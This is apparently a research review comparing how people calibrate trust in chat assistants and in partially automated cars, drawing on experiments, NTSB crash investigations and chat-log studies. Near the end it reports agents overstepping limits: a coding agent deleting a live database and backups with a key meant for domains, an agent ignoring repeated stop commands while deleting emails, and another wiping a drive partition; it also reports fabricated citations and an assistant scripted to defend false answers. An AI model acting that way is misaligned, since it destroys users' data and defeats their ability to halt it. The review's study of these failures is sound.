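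Sources seemed to help more. On 11 occasions, people reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then found from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But people chose when to check, so those who did may have already been more careful or more suspicious. People still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases in which they checked sources.

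Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. The researchers randomly assigned whether its reply included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

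Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report in *PaperTrail* that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Blanchard and colleagues add that noticeable contradictions also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

This is probably because a link to the right page makes an answer easier to check, so under the earlier rule more answers become worth checking. An explanation doesn't make checking easier unless it contains something the user can test, and it may make an error seem less likely because the answer sounds complete.

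The Theta experiment suited this kind of check because each question had a short factual answer. In ordinary use, a link may be broken, irrelevant or hard to understand, as some participants in the think-aloud study found. Following links also takes time, and one person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would probably not read a source if she was in a hurry. Others preferred a short excerpt beside the claim, which would make the check quicker.

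Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a more detailed version of this idea. Their program, PaperTrail, splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims that the answer leaves out. The team tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source quotations for the other.

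PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the draft (average similarity to the original was 0.75, compared with 0.73). They also found PaperTrail harder to use. The researchers think learning the interface in limited time left people with less attention for editing.

The experiment cannot show whether this was overreliance, because the similarity score measures how much people edited the draft, not whether they left errors in it. People could reasonably keep most of a sound draft as long as they removed any unsupported claims. Lower trust without more editing could mean that people ignored real problems, or that PaperTrail made them doubt sentences that were fine.

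### Warmth as a misleading cue

A chatbot's friendliness could affect how users treat its answers, even though it doesn't indicate whether they are right. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. One group got neutral replies. The other got the same replies after the researchers had the chatbot rewrite them with emotional words and emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

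After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = .030). The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also almost twice as high, but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the two effects are so similar that warmth may simply increase agreement whether the answer is right or wrong.

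Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The researchers describe warmth's influence as subconscious because only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. But people often leave out reasons when explaining a decision, so this is weak evidence that they were unaware of that influence.

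Warmth also had no significant effect on checking, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to visit them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. When they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, they visited websites more often and were less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They rated difficulty only after choosing an answer, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already disagreed with the chatbot.

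Visiting ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy. The study's design made this likely, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could confirm the mistake. People who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used such tools more than usual. People who habitually ask a second AI may be better at research in other ways, so their higher accuracy does not show that a second AI's answer is a good check.

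### How the signals compare

In the table, changes are relative to the same assistant without the signal. For PaperTrail, the comparison is with ordinary source quotations.

| Signal | Accuracy of the signal | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Not established | Up 6 points | Down 6 points | No significant change |
| Uncertainty of each argument (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Not established | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | No significant change |
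| One score per answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Usually higher uncertainty for wrong answers | Up 3 points, possibly chance | Up 6 points, possibly chance | No significant change |
| High or low confidence (Warren and colleagues) | None, by design | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| General warning (Bo and colleagues) | None, same for every answer | Down | Not established | Not established |
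| Shaded words (Bo and colleagues) | Not established | Down | Up | Often longer |
| Answer left for the user to work out (Bo and colleagues) | Not a signal of accuracy | Down | Not established | Often longer |
| Explanations (Kim and colleagues) | None, shown with right and wrong answers alike | Up | Down | Not established |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Depends on what users find at the link | Down | No rise | Time to open and read them |
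| Claims matched with evidence (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Tested only for finding claims | Not measured | Not measured | Harder to use |
| Warm tone (Yazan and colleagues) | None, by design | Up | Possibly down | Not established |

Only links to sources clearly improved people's decisions about when to follow the assistant. The other signals that reduced overreliance either raised underreliance or did not reliably improve these decisions. The experiments used different questions and measures, so the table can show the direction of each effect but cannot rank the signals by effect size.

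### Inaccurate signals and unused signals

A signal can fail because it does not separate right answers from wrong ones, or because people do not act on it. Better confidence estimates would solve the first problem but not the second. The made-up labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment clearly had the first problem. People responded to them a little, but ideal users would have ignored them.

The single percentages in the medical experiment were much better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87, 75, 55 and 42 per cent, and three of the right answers had scores of 52, 21 and 7 per cent. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.92. Seven answers are far too few to show how well the method works in general, but these are the scores that participants saw.

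On a yes-or-no question, people could have chosen the opposite of any reply that was more likely to be wrong than right. For these seven answers, this rule would have avoided three of the four errors but rejected one of the three right answers. Participants who saw the scores accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, slightly more than people who saw no scores.

Uncertainty information may have failed to improve accuracy because participants did not use the scores. This seems more likely than the explanation Villavicencio and colleagues suggest, that the scores may have been overconfident, because the seven scores averaged 48 per cent uncertainty, not far below the 57 per cent of answers that were wrong. Some participants said they did not understand where the percentages came from, and others thought the percentages did not always match the quality of the answers. With only eight questions,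 people also had little opportunity to learn how reliable the scores were.

PaperTrail may be another case of people not acting on a signal, since their trust fell but they did not edit more. This case is less certain because the accuracy of PaperTrail's warnings is unknown. On two sets of test papers, 69 and 63 per cent of the claims it extracted matched a reference claim, and it found 62 and 88 per cent of the reference claims. These figures measure how well it finds claims, not how well it judges whether the evidence supports them. If many of its warnings were false, the NASA researchers were right not to edit more.

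Sometimes a signal prompts people to check an answer, but checking does not help. The participants with the diagram searched the web about twice as often when an answer was wrong as when it was right, but this did not make them more accurate. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a search could lead to the same misleading answer that the chatbot had given. A more accurate confidence score would not help much in either case, because users would need better evidence or help understanding it.

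Improving the signal can help in other cases. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. The gain still depends on users noticing the wording and knowing how to respond. Clear labels could reduce some of the confusion that Warren and colleagues found, for example by stating how often answers with a given score were right on similar questions.

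Researchers could separate these causes by giving one group a perfect signal that marks every wrong answer and no right ones, and another group the model's real confidence scores. They would tell each group how accurate its signal was. If people with the perfect signal still accepted many wrong answers, better confidence estimates alone would not be enough. If they rejected nearly all the wrong answers while the other group did not, the main problem would be the inaccuracy of the real scores.

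## Records of real use in cars and in chat

Records of real use show how people behave when no researcher has planted errors or asked them to pay attention. Crash investigators can reconstruct what a driver and a car did second by second, and researchers can read thousands of conversations with chatbots. These records include dangers that no experiment could create, but they seldom show what people believed or how often the system failed in similar situations.

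### A stopped car on a quiet interstate

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was in the middle of three lanes, on a straight, lit and dry road with sparse traffic. It was traveling at 74.7 mph, and the speed limit was 70 mph. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

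The NTSB worked out much of the last half-minute from the car's own data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 s | The car told the driver to look at the road, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 12 s | The Honda came into his line of sight |
| 8 s | The car gave the same alert again, after another 5 seconds or more |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | He looked at the central screen |
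| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road |

He had been following directions to a charging station. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The Honda was still about 270 metres away when the second alert sounded. A woman driving ahead of him, in a car without cruise control, had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

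The Ford had two systems that might have braked. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Its emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it acts only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. It was switched on but did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark, and the investigators concluded that the crash was likely outside the system's capabilities. The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data, so it is unknown whether the car failed to detect the Honda or detected it but did not treat it as a hazard.

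The driver had little chance of learning about this weakness. According to the owner's manual, emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, although the manual warns that it may work less well at night. Ford also allowed hands-free driving on this stretch of road, at up to 80 mph. A driver could easily take that permission to mean the car is most dependable there.

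Experience would probably not have corrected him. His car had covered 11,970 miles. If a driver meets a stationary car in a fast lane once every 100,000 miles, he had only about an 11 per cent chance of having seen how BlueCruise responds to one, even if he had used it the whole time. The NTSB notes that drivers may learn from straight, empty roads that they do not need to intervene, which is true on nearly every such trip.

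This is harder than telling motorways from winding roads. The system may have been extremely reliable on quiet motorways and still have had almost no chance of stopping for a stationary car at 75 mph. A driver who matched their trust to the system's reliability on each type of road would have trusted it most here. Only a driver who knew about this weakness, or who kept watching regardless, would have been prepared for the Honda.

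Rare hazards are also harder for people to notice. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments with short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it from less than half a second of footage, but when only 1 per cent did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. The San Antonio driver's longest recorded look at the road in the last five seconds was 0.4 seconds, and he had no reason to expect a stopped car.

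### How short glances reset the attention monitor

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds straight, the car alerts them. If they still don't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. But looking at the road for 0.2 seconds usually resets the timer. A driver could therefore spend 96 per cent of the time looking away without triggering an alert, by repeatedly looking at a screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds.

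In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second. The timer reset each time he looked at the road, and the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of roughly the last 30 seconds.

The San Antonio driver's glances also show how counting glances can mislead researchers who measure trust. He looked up three times in five seconds, while drivers who were typing on the German test track looked at the road an average of 1.5 times in 20 seconds. By that count he would seem far more watchful than they were, but none of his glances lasted long enough for him to recognise a stationary car.

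The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, has stricter criteria. A car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, and also when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Only a look at the road of at least 2 seconds resets the 10-second count. Under the 3-second limit, the San Antonio driver's last alert would have come at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8. None of his looks at the road in the final five seconds would have reset the count, so the car could have kept warning him.

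Even a strict monitor measures only where a driver's eyes point, and its limit on looking away need not reflect the car's weaknesses. Ford did not design BlueCruise to require more attention in difficult conditions such as roadworks. A fixed limit requires the same care everywhere, like a general warning under a chatbot's answers. A shorter limit above 65 mph, where the cruise control does not respond to stationary cars, would make drivers more attentive where the system is less reliable, even if their trust in it did not change.

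In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when their short glances away from the road add up. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, to require better monitors in all new cars with partial automation. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. The European Union has made distraction warnings compulsory in all new vehicles from July 2026.

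The car's limits will change too. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, day or night. Between 62 and 90 mph they only have to start braking, so a car traveling at 75 mph could meet the new rule and still hit a stopped vehicle. Drivers who learned the limits of a 2022 Ford will have to learn different ones.

### Philadelphia and the limits of blaming overreliance

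Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph and killed their drivers. The crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Investigators estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis at some point. At 45 mph she would have had nearly 8 seconds to see the stopped cars instead of about 5, although another car swerving out of her lane may have blocked her view for part of that time.

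The attention monitor recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators asked another person in the same position to look at a phone, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

The NTSB (2026) said in a news release that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The evidence is much better for the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober and had owned the car since it was new. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could have caused a crash without any misplaced trust. Investigators could not interview the Philadelphia driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise, and they inferred overreliance partly from the way she held her phone.

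Their report also states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. That claim is too strong, because they themselves could not establish the Philadelphia driver's experience, and the San Antonio driver's 12,000 miles do not show that he knew about a speed limit missing from the manual. Drivers can know how a system usually behaves without knowing when it will fail.

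### Tesla's Autopilot and the counting of crashes

Several earlier NTSB investigations involved Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The first was of a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his trip, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

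After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. In the cars the NTSB investigated, Tesla left drivers to judge whether conditions were suitable, whereas Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways. Ford's restriction did not prevent the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because both happened on roads that Ford had approved.

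Crash reports cannot show how common such overreliance is, because a driver going 75 mph who brakes in time for a stopped car normally leaves no record. Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a stopped car that their system will ignore, and 990 of them brake or steer away. The files would contain ten crashes, perhaps all involving people who trusted their car too much, and nothing about the 990 drivers who were watching.

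The totals for different makers are hard to compare as well. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. But Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The figures also don't include how far people drove with each system. Tesla's high total may therefore be due more to its data collection than to its drivers.

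To estimate a system's reliability in a particular situation, researchers would need to know how often the situation arose and how often the system handled it correctly. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars to record when partial automation is available, which alerts it gives and when it develops faults. These records would help explain crashes, but researchers could not use them to calculate how often a system stops for stationary cars unless the records also included uneventful encounters.

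### What owners report and what their cars record

Owners can describe ordinary drives that don't appear in crash records. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online questionnaire that 1,137 people answered between November 2020 and January 2021. Respondents who had partially automated cars rated their agreement with statements about the automation from 1 to 5.

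| Statement | Average | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the car to keep its speed and distance | 4.41 | 89% | 5% |
| I trust the car to stay centred in its lane | 3.89 | 72% | 14% |
| I can trust my partly automated car | 3.97 | 77% | 10% |
| I monitor the car's performance most of the time | 4.34 | 88% | 5% |

Owners trusted speed control more than lane centring, as drivers did in the short tests of five cars described earlier. Their trust therefore has some functional specificity, which seems to last long after the first drive. The survey did not measure how well either function worked, so we can't tell whether the half-point gap is the right size. The answers also don't show which roads or speeds owners had in mind. An owner could give speed control the highest rating after years of smooth motorway driving without having met the situation in which it does nothing.

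The researchers recruited many respondents at Tesla charging stations, through owners' clubs and among Toyota's staff, and 80 per cent were men. Enthusiasts probably trust their cars more than average owners do, and may know more about them. Trust was closely related to how safe people felt (standardised coefficient 0.69), so high trust ratings may partly reflect calm driving conditions.

People also report their own attention unreliably. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The 88 per cent of owners who said they monitored the car most of the time may have been just as sincere, but the survey had no cameras to check their answers. Interviews can reveal more of what people do. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) describe their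 earlier interviews with 103 users of Tesla's systems. In those interviews, misplaced trust went along with looking away, driving while tired and even falling asleep.

Drivers' trust also differs between makes of car. The NTSB cites a survey of owners of partly automated cars from three makers. All of the systems required constant supervision, yet between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the maker, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this reported doing more other things at the wheel. Some systems may have steered better than others, but none well enough to justify this level of trust.

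Better steering can encourage inattention. According to research reviewed by the NTSB, drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with a later system that steered for longer stretches than with an earlier one from the same maker. Systems that share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely keep people more engaged, because drivers can feel the imperfections. A slight wobble could be a useful cue if it made drivers watch the steering. But drivers couldn't judge from it how the car responds to stopped cars, so with a car that steers badly and brakes well, they could learn to worry about the wrong function.

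Like self-reports, logs of when automation is on have limits as evidence of drivers' trust. A ten-minute log from earlier in the San Antonio trip shows the Ford changing several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise, but not whether the driver or the car made each change. The same ambiguity affects the figures for Volvo drivers on sharp curves. Frequent switches on difficult roads could come from a cautious driver or from a system that kept switching itself off.

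More encouragingly, the same log shows that the driver responded quickly to clear instructions. Twice, BlueCruise left hands-free mode and prompted him to hold the wheel, and both times he did so within 2 seconds. It gave no such prompt when the car passed 65 mph.

### When users question a chatbot

In chat, the trace a user leaves is the next message, which may ask for a source, dispute the answer or move on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 real assistant replies, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections, one that people had shared publicly and one from users who had agreed to have their chats collected. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

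A language model labelled each of these responses as checking ("Are you sure?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") or accepting (carrying on without visible doubt). Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the replies. A person reviewed 200 responses with each of the first two labels, and agreed with 89 per cent of the checking labels and 92 per cent of the challenging ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

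How often users questioned replies varied with the task. Biswas and Lin identified the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the largest share of replies, about 70 per cent or more. This group included 14.0 per cent of the longer conversations about technical help, 12.4 per cent of those seeking information and 5.2 per cent of those about writing.

Users might question technical answers more because assistants make more mistakes there, but the researchers did not grade the answers for correctness, so the records are not enough to confirm this. Technical mistakes are also easier to find than mistakes in something like a suggested opening for a letter, which may have no right answer. Someone who runs code and gets an error message may come back and complain, but the complaint does not show that they expected the code to fail.

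Even the overall figure has no clear meaning without the assistant's error rate. Suppose 10 per cent of answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 replies, users would question 287, which could include all 100 wrong answers or none of them. The logged percentage would be the same in both cases.

A reply's wording only weakly predicted what the user did next. After adjustment for topic, length and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher when a reply expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 per cent higher. When users sought technical help, they checked slightly more and challenged less if the reply expressed uncertainty, which is roughly how users should respond to a useful expression of doubt. The effect may be weak because users ignore such phrases, or because they have learned that assistants hedge right and wrong answers alike.

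About 32 per cent of the replies mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.3 per cent contained a web address. Allowing for errors in detecting such language, Biswas and Lin put the ratio of references to authority to links at between 10 and 20 to one. Links were the only aid in the previous experiments that clearly improved people's decisions, so it would matter if they were rare. But users probably saw more links than were recorded. In the records from Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web, 40 per cent of the replies that seemed to cite something had no surviving source, and the export may have removed some of the sources.

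If users adjusted their trust from one answer to the next, questioning one reply should make them more likely to question another. It seems to do so only slightly, if at all. The raw increase is 25.5 percentage points, but this mostly reflects differences between conversations, since some users are more doubtful throughout and some subjects attract more doubt. Comparisons within the same conversation give estimates from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 7.6, depending on the method and the length of the conversations included. Failing to become more watchful could be a mistake when errors come in groups, as they did in the linked physics problems, but it is reasonable if the assistant's reply settled the question.

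The biggest gap in these records is what users do outside the chat window. A user who confirms an answer on a website and carries on counts as accepting it. A conversation log would have missed all the website visits in the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots. The true rate of checking could therefore be much higher than 28.7 per cent and could differ between tasks in ways the conversations do not show.

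### Copying and pasting as a sign of overreliance

A fuller record of what people do on screen might fill part of this gap. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying while people worked with an assistant. The study did not record ordinary use, because the researchers recruited 77 people from two universities, paid them $25 each and told them to use the assistant, which had instructions to give false information and defend it if challenged.

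Participants ranked items needed to survive on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, then counted how many ended up in each person's work. A program divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones so the researchers could see which habits were associated with more errors.

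In the travel task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. No one who began by reading the task carefully was in a group with high overreliance. In the ranking task, one group with high overreliance went back to the assistant's answer before placing each item, while a group with low overreliance read it once and then worked alone.

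Some people who relied far too much on the assistant hesitated for a long time, questioned it, and then accepted its answer anyway. Biswas and Lin would count such a question as scrutiny. A conversation log can therefore record a check that did not prevent overreliance, just as BlueCruise recorded glances at the road that were too short to be useful.

The patterns need testing on new people before anyone relies on them. The program found 154 groups of behaviour, of which 18 had significantly high or low overreliance. Some involved very few participants, and the hesitation pattern came from only nine. With so many groups, a few could look meaningful by chance, although Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only groups whose scores held up in data they had set aside.

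A more basic difficulty is that someone who copies everything keeps the correct information along with the errors, so copying whole paragraphs may be a sign of reliance in general. Liu and colleagues hope that such signs will let assistants step in while a person is working. Suppose an assistant interrupted whenever someone pasted an unedited paragraph, and people were as likely to paste a paragraph with an error as one without. If 5 per cent of the paragraphs contained an error, 19 out of 20 interruptions would come when nothing was wrong, and users would soon have good reason to ignore them.

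## Where the comparison between driving and chat holds and fails

Drivers trust partly automated cars more on some roads than on others. An assistant is likewise more reliable on some tasks than on others. By analogy, its users should be able to vary their trust by task if designers give them cues as useful as those on the road. The argument needs four conditions to hold in both settings:

1. People notice a cue before they rely on the system.
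2. The cue predicts the system's errors, and not just danger.
3. People can act on the cue in time.
4. Outcomes correct mistaken trust.

### Noticing a cue and acting on it

A driver can usually see a bend or a bank of fog several seconds before the car reaches it, but other limits of the automation come without warning. For example, nothing on the road changes when a car with BlueCruise starts going too fast for its cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles.

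Chat users know what they are about to ask, which gives them one cue even earlier than drivers get. But they don't know which detail of the question will mislead the assistant, and they see its confident or hesitant tone only once it answers. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people learn where a tool fails from fewer examples if it fails where they expected. In their experiment with AI-drawn diagrams, whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watched anything about AI. That analysis was exploratory, but such people may still expect an AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard.

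Road cues predict a car's errors in some cases but not others. Lane keeping gets worse on sharp bends but hardly changes on gentle ones, and a road can look dangerous without being difficult for the car. In chat, the kind of task can be a very good cue, judging by OpenAI's success rates of 79 and 25 per cent for two kinds of work, but people have to recognise which kind of task they have. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

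Chat leaves people more time to act than driving does. The stopped car in San Antonio was in view for 12 seconds, while someone with a doubtful answer about a contract may have until next week. But the extra time helps only people who can find and understand better evidence.

### How mistakes come to light

Drivers' trust in a system settles quickly. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A driver can learn how a car follows traffic in five drives, but is unlikely to meet a rare hazard in so few, so trust can settle before the driver has seen the system's worst failures.

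Chat users may get even less correction. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79 per cent of these, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Some users probably noticed the mistakes and said nothing. In 63 per cent of the 100,000 conversations, the user wrote only one message, so anyone who spotted a mistake and closed the window left no trace. Among longer conversations, the share of failures where the user gave no sign of noticing was lower, but still 50 per cent. The company running the assistant learns nothing from these unreported failures, even if the user does.

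When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. They also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not object to them.

Other people may discover an error long after the user has acted on it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. One involved a Deloitte report for which an Australian government department paid A$440,000. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication.

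### Why an assistant is harder to judge than a car

Nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, or every task that people might give an assistant. But engineers can describe most roads using features such as speed, weather and lane markings, many of which drivers can also see. Requests to an assistant have no comparable set of features. For example, a user can ask it to turn a lease into a quiz for new tenants, a task that perhaps no tester has ever tried.

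Experience also transfers less safely between questions than between roads. One wide motorway bend is much like the next, but changing a single word in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Fluent wording is a misleading cue to an assistant's reliability, because the assistant can write just as fluently about subjects it usually gets wrong. By contrast, a smooth ride is good evidence of how well a car steers, though not of how well it brakes.

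Updates can also make what users have learned about a model out of date. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) lists the "silent model update", in which a provider changes a model and its behaviour shifts without notice to the teams using it. A person who had spent months learning where the old version failed would see the same chat window after the update, with no sign that the model had changed.

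### What makes an answer easier to check

A written answer does not change while the user examines it. It can include links to its sources or excerpts from them, and a colleague can read it too. The assistant can also decline to answer or state which part it is unsure of. A car on a motorway cannot simply stop driving when it becomes uncertain, so it has to hand over to a person who may not be ready.

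Users can also test an assistant safely by asking questions whose answers they already know, whereas drivers would risk a crash by testing whether their car brakes for stationary vehicles. Few people deliberately test their assistants, but a company could do it for them.

Agents lose much of this advantage because they act before anyone has read the result. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent working on a routine task for the company PocketOS used an access key issued for managing web domains to delete the company's live database and all its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, which is less time than the San Antonio driver had.

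Stopping an agent can also be difficult. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer and shut it down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects. The system was highly autonomous in 54 of these (90 per cent), compared with 35 per cent of all 695 incidents. The researchers warn against using these counts to infer how common each failure is, since newspapers are more likely to report a deleted database than an agent that stopped when asked. The incidents do show that an agent can leave its user less time to intervene than a car leaves its driver.

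An agent can keep the advantages of chat if it prepares an action and waits for approval, or if the user can undo the action afterwards. The means of undoing an action must be in place before the agent takes it. While clearing a project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

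### An operational design domain for assistants

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive operational design domains, which contain only listed conditions, from permissive ones, which contain everything that engineers do not exclude. BlueCruise's hands-free mode is restricted to a list of roads, while a general chat assistant is in effect permissive, because it will attempt nearly any request that its developers have not ruled out.

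*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining such domains for general AI models. A developer would specify the application, the people involved and other conditions, then assess the risks of each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design instead of aircraft in general. The proposal is meant for developers and auditors, and Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability of each harm. It offers a way to organise testing but no evidence that users would rely on a model more sensibly as a result.

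A list of tested tasks for users would need to include error rates. A design domain states where a system should work, and the road in San Antonio was inside BlueCruise's domain. "Tested on employment contracts" could likewise mean that the assistant gets 99 per cent of such questions right or only 70 per cent. Extending the list can also add to users' misconceptions, as Walker and colleagues expect will happen with drivers when cars become more reliable and their domains grow.

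An assistant that refuses tasks outside its domain must first recognise them. A car can look up its position on a map, but an assistant has to judge from the wording of a request. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to act as 21 single-purpose assistants, then gave them questions inside and outside their assigned purpose. The table shows the English results for five of the models.

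| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |

Lei and colleagues write that models failed to refuse 12.24 per cent of plain unrelated questions on average, but that figure covers just three large models. The twelve models in their main comparison, two from each of six families, failed to refuse 30 per cent.

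Newer models may well do better, but the test's unrelated questions were easier to spot than those in real work. They came from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so most were obviously out of place, whereas an employee's question about a contract could be partly legal and partly arithmetic. Refusing too much is also a problem. If an assistant turned away a quarter of suitable requests, as two of these models did, its users might take all their questions to another chatbot with no restrictions.

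### Changing trust or limiting reliance

Error rates, confidence scores and training are meant to change what users believe about a system. A design can also limit what users do, regardless of what they believe. In letters from April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can handle. It also asked Ford to let drivers use BlueCruise only when emergency braking is on. In the San Antonio crash, emergency braking was already on and did not activate, so of these two changes only a lower maximum speed could have helped.

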